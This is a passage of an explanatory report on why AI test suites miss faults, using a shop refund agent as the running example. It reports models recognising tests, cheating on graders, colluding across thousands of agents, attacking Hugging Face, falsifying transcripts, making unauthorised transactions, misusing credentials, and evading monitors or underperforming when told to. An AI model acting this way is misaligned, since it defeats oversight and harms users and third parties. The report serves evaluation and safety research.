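Developers may run tests that aren't in their public repository. For example, a team might run garak before each release without publishing the prompts or results. Safeguards on a provider's servers don't appear in the repository either. Tests that are in the repository may not work, may never be run, or may not stop a release when they fail. The sample contains many coding and browser agents and no closed-source products, so its percentages may not apply to commercial support agents like the shop's.

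### A property that nobody tested

A test suite can cover all the code, tools and written rules and still miss a dangerous reply. For example, a customer might write that her broken kettle still works if she holds the lid down with a wet cloth, and the agent might praise her ingenuity, then correctly refund $40. The agent has endorsed a dangerous idea, but the run would pass every check because none of them tests for that.

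OpenAI had a similar problem with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that it had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication.

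The update had generally done well on OpenAI's stored tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users rather than problems such as sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

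None of the evaluations before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The company had also discussed the risk and was researching related problems. The trial with users was poorly suited to finding the fault because it relied partly on their ratings and preferences, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and believes this probably contributed to the problem.

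The company chose to trust good numbers over a few experts' unease and released the update. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to treating problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates. Georgetown Law noted that, by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

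### Searching for unknown problems

Automatically generated tests can fill some gaps. HarnessTester found previously unknown faults because a model could often infer from the surrounding code what should happen, but code contains no similar evidence for detecting sycophancy. Petri and Bloom generate conversations instead of code tests, but a person still supplies the scenarios or describes the behaviour to look for.

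Some newer methods start without a description of what to look for. *Hodoscope* (2026) picks out unusual actions in agents' records and ranks them for a person to review. The reviewer decides which ones are misbehaviour, so the method's performance is measured by how many actions the reviewer has to read before finding a real problem. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares changes in a model's behaviour on real users' prompts with individual training examples, then groups similar ones. The groups included changes in formatting, longer answers and faulty training data. This method needs access to the training data, so the shop couldn't use it with a hosted model.

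A search through many possible patterns will also turn up false ones. Suppose a program tests 1,000 statements about how a new model behaves, and 20 of them are true. The statements can be as specific as "when asked to summarise a famous novel, the model writes more than 100 words over 20% of the time". If the program finds 16 of the true statements and wrongly accepts 5% of the other 980, it reports 65 patterns, of which 49 are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) therefore proposes judging such programs by their false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false, which would be about 75% in this example. The program cannot find patterns outside the set of statements it tests.

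A person also has to decide whether a real pattern is a fault. For example, a comparison of GPT-4o's replies before and after the update might have shown that the new ones agreed with users more often, but in the user trial this could have looked like an improvement.

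## Behaviour that differs between tests and real use

The refund agent could pass every case in the shop's suite and still behave worse with customers. It might recognise the cases as tests, or they might have been in its model's training data. Some faults appear only over long tasks or when several agents work at once, and real customers may not resemble the ones in the suite.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

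Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls it "a standing confounder" for tests of scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Needham and colleagues, and separately Apollo Research and OpenAI, had already published studies of the problem in 2025.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the test awareness of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished record and judged whether it came from a test. A monitor searched the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

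| Source of the records | Copy judged it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. It identified nearly every scheming test, but the model's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them. A model that rarely mentions tests in its reasoning may therefore still be able to recognise them.

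Researchers also look for awareness that a model doesn't put into words. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), they compared the internal activations of six open models on real users' conversations and on test questions, and found the direction in which the two differed. They could then push a model along that direction:

new activation = a + αc

Here a is the original activation, c is a vector in the direction they found, and α sets how far to push the activation along c. A negative α should make the model less aware. The direction may also reflect other differences between the two sets, such as their topics, so a change in behaviour afterwards might not be due to the change in awareness.

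### What changes when awareness changes

Suppose the refund agent breaks the rules in 5% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 98% of test cases correctly and misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, its failure rate will be 0.1% in the test suite and 4.75% with customers. Running the suite more times would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate with customers.

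An agent can also respond to signs of a test without any strategy. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this fragility, and distinguishes it from cases where the agent uses the signs to pursue different aims in different settings. If every test order at the shop cost a round number, and the agent handled round numbers better, the suite would overstate the agent's reliability. The shop can check for both problems by running each case twice, once with typical test data and once with details copied from a real order.

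Anthropic has tried directly suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness that it is being tested. According to the model's system card (the developer's published account of how it tested the model), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. The model may therefore be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested. But checking whether a request is a test may also be one of the ways the model detects misuse, in which case it would run the same check on real users and refuse their harmful requests too.

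In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures, but mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was aware of being tested at a significant rate, and did not always say so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But across Apollo's tests, 41.1% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the maximum, included a mention that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

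High awareness doesn't prove that a model behaves well only when tested. Awareness can also make a model look worse, because the model may be careless about damage in what appears to be a toy environment. In a separate comparison on replayed coding work, OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some evidence that the improvement is real, although the filter misses any awareness the models didn't express.

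### Leaked cases and gamed graders

A model's training data may have included some of the test cases, which can raise its score. If 100 of a suite's 500 cases were in the training data and the model passes all of those, but only 60% of the others, it scores 68%. Such overlap is hard to rule out for public suites, as with the SWE-bench Pro scores discussed earlier. The shop's private cases are safer, but they can leak too, for example if someone pastes them into the agent's instructions as examples of good answers.

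An agent that has never seen the test cases can still cheat while it works on them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In one software task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness.

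| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved the task legitimately if it couldn't cheat. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

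METR takes some comfort from how openly the model cheated, since a developer that catches this would probably catch worse behaviour too. But it adds that a future model with much less visible misconduct could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

Testers can build tests that measure cheating. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark of offensive security tasks, and made the answers also available through a system that the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that a zero on this test is only limited evidence about behaviour on other tasks.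 Astra also reasoned a good deal about the test itself, mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

If the grader reads the refund records, a simpler precaution is for the shop to let the agent change them only through the refund tool. Otherwise, the agent could pass by editing the records instead of paying the customer.

### Long tasks, memory and other agents

When the test runner restores the starting state before each run, it also removes anything that builds up over time. Suppose a manager approves a one-off $400 refund, and the agent saves a note that this customer is exempt from the refund limit. A week later, the customer asks for $300 and the agent pays it. No test case that starts with an empty memory can produce this failure.

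Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, even if it has no memory. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of going seriously wrong, a test case with five actions fails about 0.5% of the time, but a task with 500 actions fails about 39% of the time. The agent may also correct some of its mistakes or build on them, so measuring the actual failure rate requires running some long tasks.

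In the July incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

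Many of these agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. They worked together to find a way to fool the automated scorer, apparently mainly to learn how it worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that agents of similar ability could not have managed alone, even with much more time. A suite that runs one agent at a time would have missed this behaviour.

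The agents also tried to tamper with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained falsified entries, all small. A grader that reads transcripts therefore needs a log that the agent can't alter.

This happened during a test, so it doesn't show a model behaving well in tests and badly in use. The investigation was also narrow. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the main model was an internal one and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The rates therefore can't be applied to a released model or to a shop with one support agent.

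Test suites can include other agents once someone knows to look for the problem. OpenAI built a browsing task with a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, and revised it repeatedly to draw out bad behaviour. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none. OpenAI says its measurements still don't cover agents that contact one another while working for the same user in the same harness, although staff had noticed such contact in internal testing.

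### Different requests, different failure rates

Test writers choose difficult cases on purpose, so a suite usually contains a far larger share of them than real use does. This can make a worse model look better. For example, a model might score higher on a shop's test suite because it is better at difficult requests, such as disputes over earlier partial refunds, yet make more mistakes in real use because it is worse at ordinary ones.

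| Failure rate | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 1% | 2% |
| Difficult requests | 10% | 5% |
| Suite, half of it difficult | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Real use, 2% of it difficult | 1.18% | 2.06% |

The new model does better on the suite, but customers would see nearly twice as many failures. The shop can correct for this by weighting each group of cases by its share of real requests, as long as the cases within each group are typical.

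The instructions in a test may also differ from those in the product. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the runs designed to provoke them. When the prompt included the product's default rules on asking for confirmation, the rate was 7.4%. Astra's rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, so a comparison without the rules would exaggerate how much Sol and Astra differ for users.

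In real use, the outcome of one interaction can also affect later ones. A customer who discovers that a certain phrase gets her $400 can use it again and tell her friends, whereas a test suite would record the same outcome as one failed run.

Difficult test cases are still useful because they find faults that might take months to appear in ordinary use. But their error rates don't predict how often errors will occur in real use, and OpenAI states that the rates on its difficult prompts are not representative of real traffic.

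### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested a way of making such forecasts, which they call deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Grade the replies, and use the share with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast.
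5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

Researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or lying about tool use. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

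Where the real rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of real prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven of 13, about what guessing would achieve. These success rates are uncertain because there were so few comparisons, but the gap is large.

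The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across three releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where rates changed a lot, giving the closer forecast in eight of 11 cases.

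The least accurate forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

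The same model grader produced both the forecast and the real rate. Any kind of lie it fails to detect is missing from both figures, so they can match while both are too low. The simulation also covers only one reply per conversation, and OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

Replayed conversations reduce evaluation awareness. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

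### Replays for agents and for outsiders

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot, because its tools may read or change things that have since changed or disappeared. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model write the tools' responses, using a saved copy of the code, examples of past responses and the original conversation.

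In a test of realism, another model saw a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. The model picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it.

OpenAI used the method before releasing Astra, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret token and used it to read messages without permission.

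This replay was less convincing than the earlier one. The judge chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced the original records, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the simulation. OpenAI treats the results more as a sign of risk inside the company than as a measure of safety for outside users.

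Outside testers don't have access to the private user conversations that a developer holds. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to forecast misbehaviour by three GPT-5 models. The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average. For misbehaviour in agents' work, such as false claims to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds. Old chats may give testers a rough idea of how a chatbot will behave, but they are a poor basis for testing an agent that handles refunds.

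The shop could get better test material from its own records by replaying last month's requests with a new model and a test copy of the database, after removing personal details. The requests should be recent, because Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the instructions may explain part of that.

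### Faults that simulations have found

Artificial tests can reveal serious faults even when nobody knows how often those faults would occur in real use. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute placed it in simulated security challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets without being asked to. Its actions included writing malicious code for an open-source project and creating fake identities to deceive the developers. Other language models simulated all the tools, so no real system was at risk.

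When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the number fell to two in 500. The shop should therefore state limits in the agent's instructions as well as in the tool's code. Two violations in 500 would still be too many for an agent that can do real damage.

Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think the target was fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. But the institute notes that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of scope. The institute was running further experiments on this when OpenAI published the results.

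Developers can also require a model to pass a test before use. OpenAI now has alignment evaluations that can block an Astra model before staff start using it as a coding agent.

### Hidden test data

A tester can prevent leaks by keeping the test cases secret. On 27 July 2026, NIST announced its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs models on datasets that the models' developers can't see. Researchers contribute unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models voluntarily. According to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, the first evaluations start in August. They cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

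Hidden data makes memorised answers much less likely, and every model gets the same scoring. But a model can still recognise a test from the form of its questions, even if it hasn't seen them before. The cases may also differ from what a particular customer needs. NIST warns that early results rest on few datasets and shouldn't be taken to predict performance in all real applications, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The shop can also use hidden tests, by having someone outside the development team write a set of refund cases and keep it from the developers.

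### Staged release, monitoring and expert review

A staged release gives the new version to a small group first. If the shop sends it 10% of its 10,000 monthly requests, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in the first month. On average, it would cause one wrong payment that month instead of ten. The benefit depends on someone noticing that payment and on the first group being typical. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update didn't expose the problem because the users liked the update.

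OpenAI now restricts internal access to new Astra models before opening them to more staff. It also tightened its controls on training after the Hugging Face attack. It paused some training for two weeks and delayed a large training run until 28 August, when the run met new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's account of the model's development.

Monitoring extends testing to real requests after release. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, and its monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Actions alone are often enough to detect highly destructive behaviour, but not to distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance.

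That makes the reasoning valuable, but Astra's is less informative than Sol's. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes hide sabotage. It sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor. OpenAI asked for evasion in most of these tests, so they show what Astra can do but don't measure how often it would try. The shop's most important monitor doesn't need the reasoning, because code can compare every payment with the order's price, purchase date and earlier refunds, and alert a person when they don't match.

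Expert reviewers can investigate odd behaviour that no check was written to find. Wijk and colleagues could explain why agents had joined the attack because they had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and could read the agents' reasoning. Apollo had only three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them, which is one reason Apollo drew no firm conclusion. The shop's expert could be an experienced member of the refunds team who spends a day with the agent before each major release, reads a sample of real conversations afterwards, and writes a test case for every new fault.
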